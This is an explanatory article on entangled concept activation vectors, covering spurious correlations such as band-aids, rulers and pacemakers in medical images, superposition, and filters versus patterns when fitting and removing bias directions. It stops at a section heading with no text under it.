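# Entangled concept directions in neural networks: how they hinder finding and removing biases, and whether sparse autoencoders separate them

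## What does it mean for two concepts to be entangled in a neural network?

Two human-understandable concepts are entangled in a neural network when reading or changing one also reads or changes the other. Suppose a network that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous has learned to respond to the rulers that doctors lay beside some of them. If an engineer suppresses the part of the network's internal state that tracks rulers, and that part also tracks the ragged outline of a melanoma, the network gets worse at spotting cancer. Much of the work on finding and removing biases runs into this problem because it treats a bias as a direction in the network's internal numbers, and two concepts can share a direction, wholly or in part.

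### Activations, directions and readouts

An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers. For each input, a layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called an activation. If the layer has m units, the activation is a vector in a space of m dimensions, where m is often in the hundreds or thousands. A single number in that vector may not mean anything to a person. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wrote that the network's state is expressed in terms of pixels and units, while people think in concepts such as "striped" or "curly". To translate between the two, they looked for a direction in the network's space that matches a human concept.

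To find a concept activation vector (CAV), researchers collect some pictures that show the concept (a few dozen can be enough) and some that don't, run them all through the network, and record the activations at one layer. The CAV points from the activations without the concept towards those with it. Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups and took the vector perpendicular to its boundary. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed a version that, for a yes-or-no concept, amounts to subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it. The two methods can give rather different vectors from the same pictures, because the classifier's boundary depends on whatever separates the groups most cleanly, including signals unrelated to the concept.

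To read how strongly a new picture shows the concept, one takes the dot product of its activation with the CAV: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A high number suggests that the concept is present. To see how far two concept directions overlap, one computes their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is the dot product after dividing out the lengths. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles (are orthogonal), and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

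A toy layer with two units shows why overlap matters. In this layer, rulers push the activation along (1, 0) and ragged outlines push it along (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. A picture of a mole with a very ragged outline, of strength 5, and no ruler has the activation (3, 4). Its ruler readout is 3, the same as for a smooth mole beside a ruler of strength 3. Erasing the ruler direction sets the first number to zero, which changes the activation to (0, 4) and lowers the readout for the ragged outline from 5 to 3.2. The erasure therefore removes over a third of the evidence for cancer, even though the picture had no ruler.

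Real networks also entangle concepts, though less neatly. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a concept activation vector (CAV) for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" CAV, the top three showed women in neckties.

### Bias concepts in medical images

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training data between the label and a property that is irrelevant to the task. If a model relies on that property, the property is a bias concept. Medical images contain many properties that could become bias concepts.

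The best-known example is the band-aid in the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin photographs. According to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), the link between band-aids and benign lesions comes from a study of moles in children, which placed large colourful patches next to benign lesions. In the version of the archive used in *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), 9,209 of the 19,370 benign images contain such patches. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, found none in the cancerous images. A network that learns to treat patches as a sign of a benign lesion will therefore classify every image with a patch correctly on this data.

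How much this hurts performance depends on the measure. In the 2021 experiment, an uncorrected model tested without the patches classified benign moles no better than chance. Rieger and colleagues compared a network trained on all the images with one trained only on patch-free images, and the two had nearly equal AUROCs on patch-free test images, 0.87 and 0.88. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) These were different models, but the results don't necessarily conflict. If a missing patch raises every benign mole's cancer score somewhat, many moles could be misclassified but still rank below most cancers, and AUROC depends only on the ranking. Neither test covers melanomas with a band-aid next to them, the most dangerous case for patients.

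Rulers, unlike band-aids, are associated with cancer, because doctors often add one for scale after diagnosing a lesion as cancerous. Rieger and colleagues found some sort of measure in 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones, in what they call a very rough count. This link is far weaker than the band-aid's, but their networks still learned it. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* cites a dermatology study in which surgeons' ink marks similarly raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles, causing more false alarms.

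In chest X-rays, the usual example is the pacemaker, which can be a treatment for an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly). Unlike a band-aid, it has a real medical connection to the disease, but a model that detects pacemakers instead of enlarged hearts will miss untreated patients. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by building training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images contained the suspect object. They tested each model on images with the same correlation as its training set and on a balanced set.

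| Disease and object | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.73 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.98 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.71 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 0.98 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.85 |

*AUROC on test images with the training correlation / on balanced test images.*

The pacemaker model in the first column performs very well while the correlation holds, but close to chance when it breaks. Weng and colleagues point out that this gap doesn't prove the pacemaker is the cause, since pacemakers might occur together with something else, such as text markers on the film. So they also used an image generator to add or remove the pacemaker and measured how much the model's confidence changed. The average change was 0.36 for the fully biased model and 0.12 for the balanced one. This difference is large, though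 the balanced model's confidence still changed, presumably in part because the generator alters more than the pacemaker.

Image generators can also learn the link between cardiomegaly and pacemakers. *PRISM* (2025) used a text-guided generator to remove cardiomegaly from X-rays, and the edit also removed the pacemaker while leaving tubes and electrode stickers in place. When the generator instead removed fluid around the lungs from an image that showed both conditions, the pacemaker stayed. The cardiomegaly edit is an example of the "changing" half of entanglement, in which editing one concept also changes another.

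### Why anyone wants to label the data and unlearn the link

The obvious way to remove a spurious correlation is to discard the affected images and retrain the model. This requires the full training set, the money to retrain, and knowledge of which images are affected. For the ISIC band-aids, it would also discard nearly half of the benign examples. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper methods, such as the cycle described in *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023): find a bias, mark where it occurs, correct the model, test it, and repeat if necessary.

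A CAV can serve two steps in that cycle, bias annotation and bias unlearning. Bias annotation means marking which samples contain the bias concept and where in the sample it lies. Bias unlearning means making a trained model stop relying on the concept, either by training it a little further or by editing its activations. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) calculate a bias score for each image by taking the dot product of its activation with the CAV of the bias concept. They rank the images by this score so that a human annotator can start with those most likely to contain the bias. The same vector then specifies what the correction method should suppress, so an error in it affects both steps. If the vector points partly towards a valid sign of disease, images without the bias rank higher than they should, and the correction also weakens the valid sign,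 which is called collateral damage.

### Three conditions with one name

Researchers use "entanglement" for at least three different conditions.

Two concepts can co-occur in the data. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, beards and neckties often appear together because both appear on men. This is true of the pictures regardless of whether a network is trained on them. Only adding other pictures can change it, in this case pictures of bearded men without ties and clean-shaven men with ties.

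Two concepts can also overlap inside the network itself, when it represents them along directions that are not orthogonal. A picture containing only one of them then still moves the activation some way along the other's direction. One cause is co-occurrence in the training data. Another is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. This forces some directions to overlap, even for concepts that never appear in the same picture. New pictures at test time don't help with this, so separating the concepts requires retraining the network or finding a better way to decompose its activations.

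Finally, the overlap may exist only in the fitted vectors. A CAV is an estimate, so the examples or the fitting method can make two CAVs point in similar directions even when the network represents the concepts separately. Fitting the vectors better then solves the problem without changing the network.

Entanglement is usually measured by the cosine similarity between concepts' fitted CAVs, which can be high under any of the three explanations. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure, counting concepts as entangled when their CAVs have a similar orientation. In one place, the paper attributes this similarity to entangled representations in the network, which it traces to correlations in the dataset. In another, it attributes the similarity to fitting each CAV without any information about the other concepts. Both causes may well apply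 to beards and neckties.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead defines entanglement by readouts. A CAV for one concept is entangled with a second concept if every activation from a picture with the second concept scores higher on the CAV than every activation from a picture without that concept. This is closer to what an annotator would notice, but it doesn't isolate the cause either. If every test picture with a necktie also shows a beard, and no other picture does, even a flawless beard vector counts as entangled with neckties.

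In two experiments by Nicolson and colleagues, the overlap arose in different ways. In one, they generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes and trained three networks on three versions of the data. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When triangles were the only red shapes, a small similarity appeared. When red and triangle occurred only together, the two CAVs were nearly as similar to each other as each was to itself. Changing the data therefore changed the CAVs, but it is less clear how much of this effect came through the network. The negative examples for each CAV resembled the training pictures, so the fit could have picked up the same correlation from them. For the network trained on the second version, a standard test of which concepts matter for a class falsely indicated that red mattered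 for "striped triangles". The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it is unlikely to have used colour at all.

In the other experiment, Nicolson and colleagues changed only the negative examples used to fit CAVs for a melanoma classifier. When the negatives were images without any vascular structures, the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was most similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures", which is roughly its opposite. This pattern disappeared when the negatives were random images. The network and the positive examples stayed the same, so the difference came from the fitting. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative set caused the similarity. However, the similarity was only 0.11, and the medical CAVs were poor with either set of negatives, with accuracies between 50% and 75%. The experiment is therefore better evidence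 that fitting can create overlap than that it creates much overlap.

### The claim about sparse autoencoders

The proposal to separate entangled concepts with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) comes from the limitations section of *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. An SAE is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of learned directions, few of which are active at once. Pahde and colleagues write that "without explicit concept disentanglement (e.g., via SAEs), concept representations may be non-orthogonal", and that this entanglement harms both annotation and mitigation. They add that better disentanglement can overcome collateral damage.

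Pahde and colleagues do not test any of this. They rank images with CAVs and with single neurons, and correct models with several methods, but report no experiment with an SAE. Their conclusion lists biases in "disentangled concept spaces" as a possible topic for future work. Their results suggest that ordinary CAVs are often good enough to be useful. In the controlled tests, every correction method improved accuracy on images with the bias inserted, and they judge that accuracy on clean images stayed high.

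Non-orthogonal directions are not always a defect. Kim and colleagues noticed in 2017 that the CAVs of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are far from orthogonal, and called this natural and even useful for fine comparisons. Shared features can also help a correction. When the *Reveal to Revise* experiments trained a skin-lesion model to ignore skin markers, the share of its attention that fell on band-aids also dropped, from 45.5% to 35.0%. Pahde and colleagues suggest this may be because the underlying features were not independent.

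The larger difficulty is that the term "non-orthogonal" leaves unclear which of the three conditions an SAE is supposed to fix. An SAE learns from the activations of an already trained network. It might separate directions that overlap in those activations, and it might help researchers avoid a badly fitted CAV by providing directions to use instead. But it cannot supply the missing X-rays of enlarged hearts without pacemakers. If the network never learned to distinguish enlarged hearts from pacemakers, its activations may contain nothing for an SAE to separate.

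## Why does a network store different concepts along overlapping directions?

In superposition, a layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. This shortage of dimensions explains only small overlaps. Larger ones can arise between features that tend to occur together, because their overlap can make the network's task easier.

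### More features than dimensions

In a space of m dimensions, at most m directions can all be at right angles to one another. On a sheet of paper, for example, two arrows can be at right angles, but a third has to point at least partly towards or away from one of them. Many networks have to distinguish more concepts than their activations have dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. ResNet-18, an image classifier, scores 1,000 kinds of object from an activation of 512 numbers, and Llama 3 8B, a language model, scores more than 128,000 word pieces from 4,096 numbers.

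The limit is much looser for directions that are only nearly orthogonal. If every pair may overlap by some small fixed amount, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, also give the price. Among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, of

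√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

or more. By this formula, known as the Welch bound, the 1,000 classes of ResNet-18 require a worst overlap of only about 0.03, and the word pieces of Llama 3 8B about 0.015. In layers this wide, a shortage of dimensions would never force a cosine similarity of 0.6, the figure in the earlier toy example with rulers and ragged outlines.

Small overlaps matter because they add up. Suppose an activation h is the sum of feature directions w_j, each multiplied by the strength f_j of its feature. The readout of feature i is then

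w_i · h = ‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j.

The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum is interference from the other active features, each contributing its strength multiplied by its overlap with w_i. With 128,000 directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, a direction's squared overlaps with all the others must add up to at least 30 on average. If all those features were active at once with random signs, the interference would typically be over five times as strong as the signal. The readout works only because most features are absent from any one input.

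A neuron can respond to two features even when their directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of two orthogonal directions rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, so a readout along one picks up nothing from the other.

The same survey gives a two-dimensional example with three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. Each pair has a cosine similarity of −½. The readout then passes through a ReLU, a common operation in networks that replaces negative numbers with zero.

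| Active features, each of strength 1 | Readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because it causes only negative interference, which the ReLU removes. When two features are active, each loses half its strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel out and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder could recover them. How much information is lost overall depends on how rare the features are. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 99% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one.

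### The toy models of 2022

Researchers had long suspected that networks pack features in this way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out to demonstrate it in networks small enough to inspect. They generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezed this list x into fewer numbers and rebuilt it with the same weights W, a bias b and a ReLU:

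x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

In one experiment, the network had five dimensions for 20 features of varying importance. When the features were always active, it stored the five most important ones orthogonally and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. When five equally important features were stored in two dimensions, their directions formed a regular pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were. The ReLU makes negative interference harmless when only one feature is active. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, though it weakens the true signal a little.

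All these features were independent of one another, unlike the contents of real images. Elhage and colleagues therefore also tried features that always occurred together, and found that how the network stored them depended roughly on how much room it had. With enough room, it made them orthogonal. With less, it put them as close together as possible, so that the interference between them was positive. With even less, it merged two features a and b by storing only (a + b)/√2 and dropping the difference (a − b)/√2. The activation then doesn't contain the information about which of the two was present, so if a classifier merged pacemakers with enlarged hearts in this way, no method that worked on that layer's activations could tell them apart.

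### When interference helps

In the toy models of 2022, interference is mainly noise that the network has to filter out. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that interference between correlated features can instead supply part of the signal.

In the smallest case, two words always appear together and the layer storing them has one dimension. If each word has a weight of 0.707, the product of any two weights is ½. When both words are present, each readout gets ½ from its own word and ½ from the other, giving the correct value of 1 without a ReLU. If only one word is present, both readouts are ½, when one should be 1 and the other 0. This error doesn't increase the training loss if the words never appear separately in the training data.

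The same holds for larger sets of features whose values vary along only m independent patterns. The best network without a ReLU then projects the input onto those patterns. Feature i's own signal contributes only ‖w_i‖² f_i to its output, and interference from the other features adds the missing (1 − ‖w_i‖²) f_i.

This solution also needs smaller weights. To filter interference with a ReLU, a network needs directions of length about 1, so its squared weights add up to about d, the number of features it represents. For the projection, they add up to m, the number of dimensions. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the first sum is about ten times the second. Most training procedures include weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights and so pushes the network towards overlap between correlated features. A tight bottleneck, with far fewer dimensions than features, has the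 same effect because it leaves little room for other solutions.

Prieto and colleagues first checked this on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle. ReLU networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in that circle. Those with six to ten dimensions placed pairs of features in opposite directions, and those with 12 gave each feature its own direction.

### The bag-of-words experiment

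To get realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words, apart from common ones such as prepositions, and cut the text into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs. They represented each chunk as a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that recorded which words appeared in it. They then trained the same kind of network as in the 2022 toy models to compress these lists into a few hundred or a thousand numbers and rebuild them. Because the features are the words, anyone can read their directions off the weights without estimating them from examples.

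The twelve months came out in a circle. January appears near February and December more often than near August, and a standard summary of the raw data (its two main directions of variation) already shows the months as a ring. The learned directions for the months form the same ring, with "Christmas" and "summer" on the side of the months they go with. No two months are orthogonal, yet a decoder without a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. (R² is the share of a feature's variation that the reconstruction gets right; 1 is perfect.)

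The network's reconstruction of a word can depend heavily on the other words in the input. When "Beatles" was the only word, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real chunks its R² was above 0.5, and interference from other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the chunks that contained it. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU filtered out the interference, so the network did not falsely reconstruct the word.

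Helpful overlap doesn't dominate everywhere. In a network with 800 dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU could recover only the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached that threshold only with a ReLU, and the rest presumably didn't reach it either way.

Words with related meanings also formed clusters, such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters were clear at 200 dimensions, weaker at 800, and clear again at 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, as the argument about weights predicts. They judged this from two-dimensional maps of the directions, which distort distances, so the maps are better evidence that clusters exist than of how tight they are. Even words that the network reconstructed badly, with an R² below 0.3, were in the right cluster. Prieto and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network places a word near the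 words it usually appears with before it has the capacity to represent the word itself. A bias concept that appears in only a few percent of the images could likewise be placed near the concepts it usually appears with, even if the network represents the concept itself badly.

### Classes that compete and evidence that adds up

Correlation between features also constrains how classifiers arrange them, though it doesn't always draw their directions together. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks, from different random starting points, to compress an input to two dimensions and then decide which of seven classes it contained the most evidence for. When evidence for the classes was independent, the class directions ended up at different angles in every run. When classes were linked in pairs, so that evidence for one came with evidence for the other, the two directions in each pair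 became orthogonal, while the other angles still varied between runs. When the classes were arranged in a ring and neighbours often occurred together, nearly all runs arrived at the same arrangement, up to rotation.

The orthogonal partners look like the opposite of the Christmas and December result, probably because the tasks differ. A classifier has to pick the partner with more evidence, and positive interference would make that comparison harder, whereas a network that rebuilds a list of words has to output both. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the outcome depends on both the training objective and the correlation.

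A ruler, however, counts as evidence for the melanoma label rather than competing with it. In the networks of Stevinson and colleagues, inputs that counted as evidence for the same class received nearly the same direction. The correct answer depended only on their sum, so a network gained nothing by giving them separate directions. A ruler and a ragged outline both raise a skin classifier's melanoma score, and they occur together more often than by chance. Both the correlation and the task could therefore favour overlap between their directions. That overlap would be part of how the network learned to do well on its training data, so a better estimate of the two directions could not remove it.

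Overlap from co-occurrence can be large, and it affects the concepts a doctor would most want to keep. Unrelated features can also overlap by accident, and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) points out that this overlap also causes side effects when someone edits a feature. By the counting argument, though, accidental overlap can be small.

### Feature geometry in real models

It is uncertain whether these findings from small networks apply to large ones. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The bag-of-words network has a single compressed layer, uses the same weights to encode and decode, and only has to rebuild its input. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles in a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, but they don't fully explain when a network uses interference and when it filters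 it out. They also show that such shapes can have causes other than concepts occurring together. When they trained a network to say which of two US cities lay further north or west, the cities formed a map inside it because the task required coordinates, even though every pair of cities occurred together equally often.

Ordinary training can at least produce the tight bottleneck the argument depends on. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a standard type of image network, on small photographs in ten classes. The activations had 384 dimensions, but 29 were enough to hold 95% of the variation when weight decay was weak, and six were enough when it was strongest.

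They also examined the directions such networks use to score classes, using four image collections and five random starting points for each network. The pattern of overlaps was similar across runs, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99, and similar classes, such as "cat" and "dog", lay closer together. In one case the final layer had 100 dimensions for 100 classes, so all the directions could have been orthogonal. The overlaps still averaged 0.06, and their pattern correlated at 0.92 between runs, which a lack of room can't explain. These directions represent whole classes, though, while a bias concept would have its direction somewhere inside the network.

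For language, the link to co-occurrence is stronger. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied words for times and places. How often two months appear together in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. They used this fact alone to derive the shape that word embeddings (the vectors a model stores for words) should have. They found that shape in simple embeddings trained on Wikipedia, in larger text models and in the internal activations of a large language model, though their proof covers only the simple embeddings. Nava and Wyart (2026) extended the approach to categories in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. Words that are close in a conceptual hierarchy, such as "tree" and "plant", occur together more often. This predicts that a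 model's main directions of variation first separate plants from animals and then birds from fish. They found this order in simple embeddings and in the vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words.

Karkada and colleagues also removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics and recomputed the embeddings. The months still formed a circle, because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are associated with particular seasons, and their co-occurrences with the months were enough to rebuild it. If image networks behave similarly, breaking the direct link between a bias concept and a disease in the data may not separate their directions, as long as other features still occur with both.

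Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether such overlap affects what a model does. They computed 28 directions, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, in the embeddings of Gemma 3 models. Embeddings with over a thousand dimensions can hold 28 orthogonal directions, but many of these overlapped substantially, in a pattern similar to the one in human ratings of words. They then shifted a word along one direction and asked the model about another. Shifting "winter" toward "beautiful", for instance, also made the model more likely to call it kind. The size of these side effects was proportional to the cosine similarity between the two directions. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters showed similar but weaker effects.

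When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a transformation that removes the correlations between directions across the vocabulary, the match with human ratings fell by about 20%. They interpret this as evidence that the overlap carries information about meaning, which is plausible for kindness and beauty. But a network learns from whatever occurs together in its training data. If rulers often appear in training images of melanomas, the network could encode that link alongside the medically valid ones, and the geometry would not show that it is spurious.

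The evidence from a large vision model is weaker. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examines the directions that a sparse autoencoder found in DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. These directions overlap more than random ones would. Some form tight clusters, and some pairs point in nearly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts. Concepts that are useful for the same task also tend to lie together, such as the many that respond to the edges of objects. But how often two concepts were active together correlated only weakly with how close their directions were (0.28, or about 8% of the variation). This may be partly because the sparse autoencoder's directions are themselves estimates. DINOv2 also never had to predict a label, so its training didn't reward treating a ruler and a ragged outline as evidence for the same thing. Even so, the result is a reason to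 measure the overlap between a bias concept and a sign of disease in an image classifier, rather than infer it from how often they appear together.

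## Why can a fitted concept direction overlap with others when the network's own does not?

A fitted concept direction (CAV) can overlap with others because the example images with and without the concept also differ in other ways. If a second concept appears more often in images with the first than in images without the first, the CAV for the first also points partly towards the second, even if the network represents the two at right angles. Anyone who uses CAVs to measure how much a bias concept overlaps with a sign of disease may therefore find an overlap that the network doesn't have.

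### How co-occurrence enters a difference of means

Take a very simple layer. Each concept j has its own direction w_j of length 1, all these directions are orthogonal, and an image's activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts it contains. Write P(j | c) for the share of images with concept c that also contain j. The average activation of the images with c is then the sum of all the w_j, each multiplied by P(j | c). Subtracting the same average for the images without c gives the difference-in-means CAV:

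CAV_c = w_c + Σ_{j≠c} [P(j | c) − P(j | not c)] w_j.

The first term is the direction we want. Every other concept adds its own direction, weighted by how much more common that concept is among the images with c than among those without. These weights depend only on the choice of example images, not on the network. Adding more images of the same kind makes the averages more precise but doesn't remove the other directions, because the proportions stay the same.

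Our running example is a collection of images, some with a timestamp (T) and some with a white box (B). The box appears in 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without, as in an experiment on portraits by Erogullari and colleagues. We also assume, for illustration, that 20% of all images have a timestamp. The timestamp CAV is then w_T + 0.4 w_B.

The box CAV needs the shares the other way round. Of 1,000 images, 200 have a timestamp, and 100 of these have a box. Another 80 have a box but no timestamp. So 100 of the 180 images with a box have a timestamp (56%), as do 100 of the 820 images without one (12%), and the box CAV is about w_B + 0.43 w_T. In coordinates, the two CAVs are (1, 0.4) and (0.43, 1), and their cosine similarity is

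(0.43 + 0.4) / (1.077 × 1.090) ≈ 0.71.

The network's own directions for the two concepts are 90 degrees apart, but the fitted directions (CAVs) are only 45 degrees apart. The cosine between the CAVs is about 0.71, well above the 0.42 correlation between the two labels, because each CAV tilts towards the network's direction for the other concept.

Real concepts differ in how far they move the activation. If a box moved it twice as far as a timestamp does, the timestamp CAV would be (1, 0.8) instead of (1, 0.4). The CAV for a faint bias concept that often appears beside a prominent sign of disease can therefore point mostly in the disease's direction.

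The formula fits Erogullari and colleagues' results on CelebA. They computed a difference-in-means CAV for each of the 40 labelled attributes, and the table of cosines between CAVs closely resembled the table of attribute co-occurrences. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" had similar CAVs, while "mustache" and "makeup", which rarely occur together, had opposing ones. A network with 40 orthogonal attribute directions would have produced a similar table of cosines, so the resemblance doesn't show that the network entangles these attributes.

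Better-chosen examples can remove the extra terms. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) needed a direction for the background in bird photographs, but in their training images the type of bird and the background always went together. They therefore used 64 other birds, each shown once on land and once on water, and averaged the differences between the two activations. Each bird appears equally often in both groups, so its type cancels out. Such pairs are easy to make for a timestamp, which anyone can paste into an image, but much harder to make for a pacemaker or a ragged outline.

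### Filters and patterns

The older kind of CAV, the weight vector of a linear classifier, serves a different purpose from a difference of means. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the distinction for brain recordings. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, for example to let a paralysed patient control a device by brain activity. A pattern describes how the measurements change when the signal changes, which a surgeon needs to know to locate a brain function.

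In the simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the filter is (1, −1), while the pattern is (1, 0). The filter gives the second sensor a weight as large as the first sensor's, but negative, although the second sensor contains none of the signal. In another example, the best linear classifier gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. This cancels noise the channels share and raises the correlation with the correct label from 0.83 to 0.92.

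*Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such a quantity a suppressor variable and gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model predicts the disease better if it corrects for age, which means giving age a weight. Lighting can play the same role in photographs.

In the running example, the filter is a least-squares classifier for the timestamp. Its weights are (1, 0), because the first unit alone is enough to classify correctly, and they match the network's own direction exactly. The difference of means, which is the pattern, gives (1, 0.4).

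We can add a third unit and a distractor to this example. Brighter images push the activation along (1, 0, 1), and brightness is unrelated to either object. To cancel the effect of brightness, the filter has to subtract the third unit's activation from the first's. The pattern doesn't change, because images with and without a timestamp are equally bright on average.

| | Filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
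| Vector | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0.4, 0) |
| Angle to the true direction (1, 0, 0) | 45° | 22° |
| Score of a timestamp alone | 1 | 1 |
| Score of a box alone | 0 | 0.4 |
| Score of extra brightness of strength 1 | 0 | 1 |

The filter detects timestamps perfectly, but the pattern detects them poorly because it gives a bright image without a timestamp the same score as a timestamp.

The filter and the pattern compare differently when the goal is to remove a concept, which is commonly done by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along its CAV. For an image with only a timestamp, whose activation is (1, 0, 0), subtracting along the filter leaves (0.5, 0, 0.5). Half of the timestamp signal remains, and the third unit changes although the timestamp never affected it. Subtracting along the pattern leaves about (0.14, −0.34, 0). This removes 86% of the timestamp signal but lowers the box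 signal from 0 to about −0.34, although the image has no box.

Haufe and colleagues also proved that one can turn a filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the measurements and dividing by the variance of the filter's output. In the example, this turns (1, 0, −1) into (1, 0.4, 0). The conversion removes the correction for brightness but reintroduces the box, because the pattern includes everything that tends to vary with the timestamp. The result is the same whether the timestamp caused the box to appear or the two merely appeared together.

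A filter can also respond to correlated concepts. The filter above was unaffected by the box only because the timestamp signal was free of noise. If we add noise to each unit in the two-unit example, with the same variance as the timestamp signal, the box becomes useful evidence that a timestamp is present, and the least-squares filter becomes (1, 0.23). As the noise increases, the filter approaches the pattern, (1, 0.4). A penalty on large weights, which most CAV classifiers include, has the same effect as noise.

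*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports the extreme case, in which the representation doesn't contain the concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the network's main task, a classifier trained to detect it was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The classifier's accuracy rose with the correlation, because it used the main task's features instead. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the network represents the concept.

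### Comparisons in real networks

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues compared how closely filters and patterns match a concept's true direction. They pasted timestamps into skin images, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds with exchangeable parts. For each image, they took the true direction to be the difference between the network's activations with and without the concept. The patterns were closer to this direction than the filters were in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, and on all three datasets. However, the filters were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

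Pahde and colleagues also proved that filters are sensitive to scale. If a layer's first unit produces values 1,000 times larger, the first entry of both the true direction and the pattern grows by that factor, while the corresponding weight of an unpenalized logistic regression shrinks by it. Normalizing the units first reduces the problem, but they note that people who fit CAVs commonly skip this step.

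Pahde and colleagues then used each CAV to retrain networks so that their output no longer responded to changes along it. On skin images that all had a timestamp, an uncorrected ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of 0.54. Retraining with the pattern raised this to 0.73, and with the best of four filters to 0.60. But on clean images, the pattern lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.76, and no filter lowered it below 0.82. On hand X-rays that were all brightened, accuracy was 0.74 with the best filter and 0.67 with the pattern. They suggest that other relevant signals may have been correlated with the brightening, which is the weakness expected from the formula for the difference of means.

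They advise using patterns to remove a concept or test a network's sensitivity to it, and filters to decide whether an image contains it. Fel and colleagues likewise found that a difference of means worked better than classifier weights when they trained a network not to rely on the background of bird photographs. The advice is a reasonable default, but Fel and colleagues had paired images. With unpaired images, a pattern avoids the filter's problem with distractors but includes whatever co-occurs with the concept, which for a bias concept in medical images may well be the disease.

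### False results in sensitivity tests

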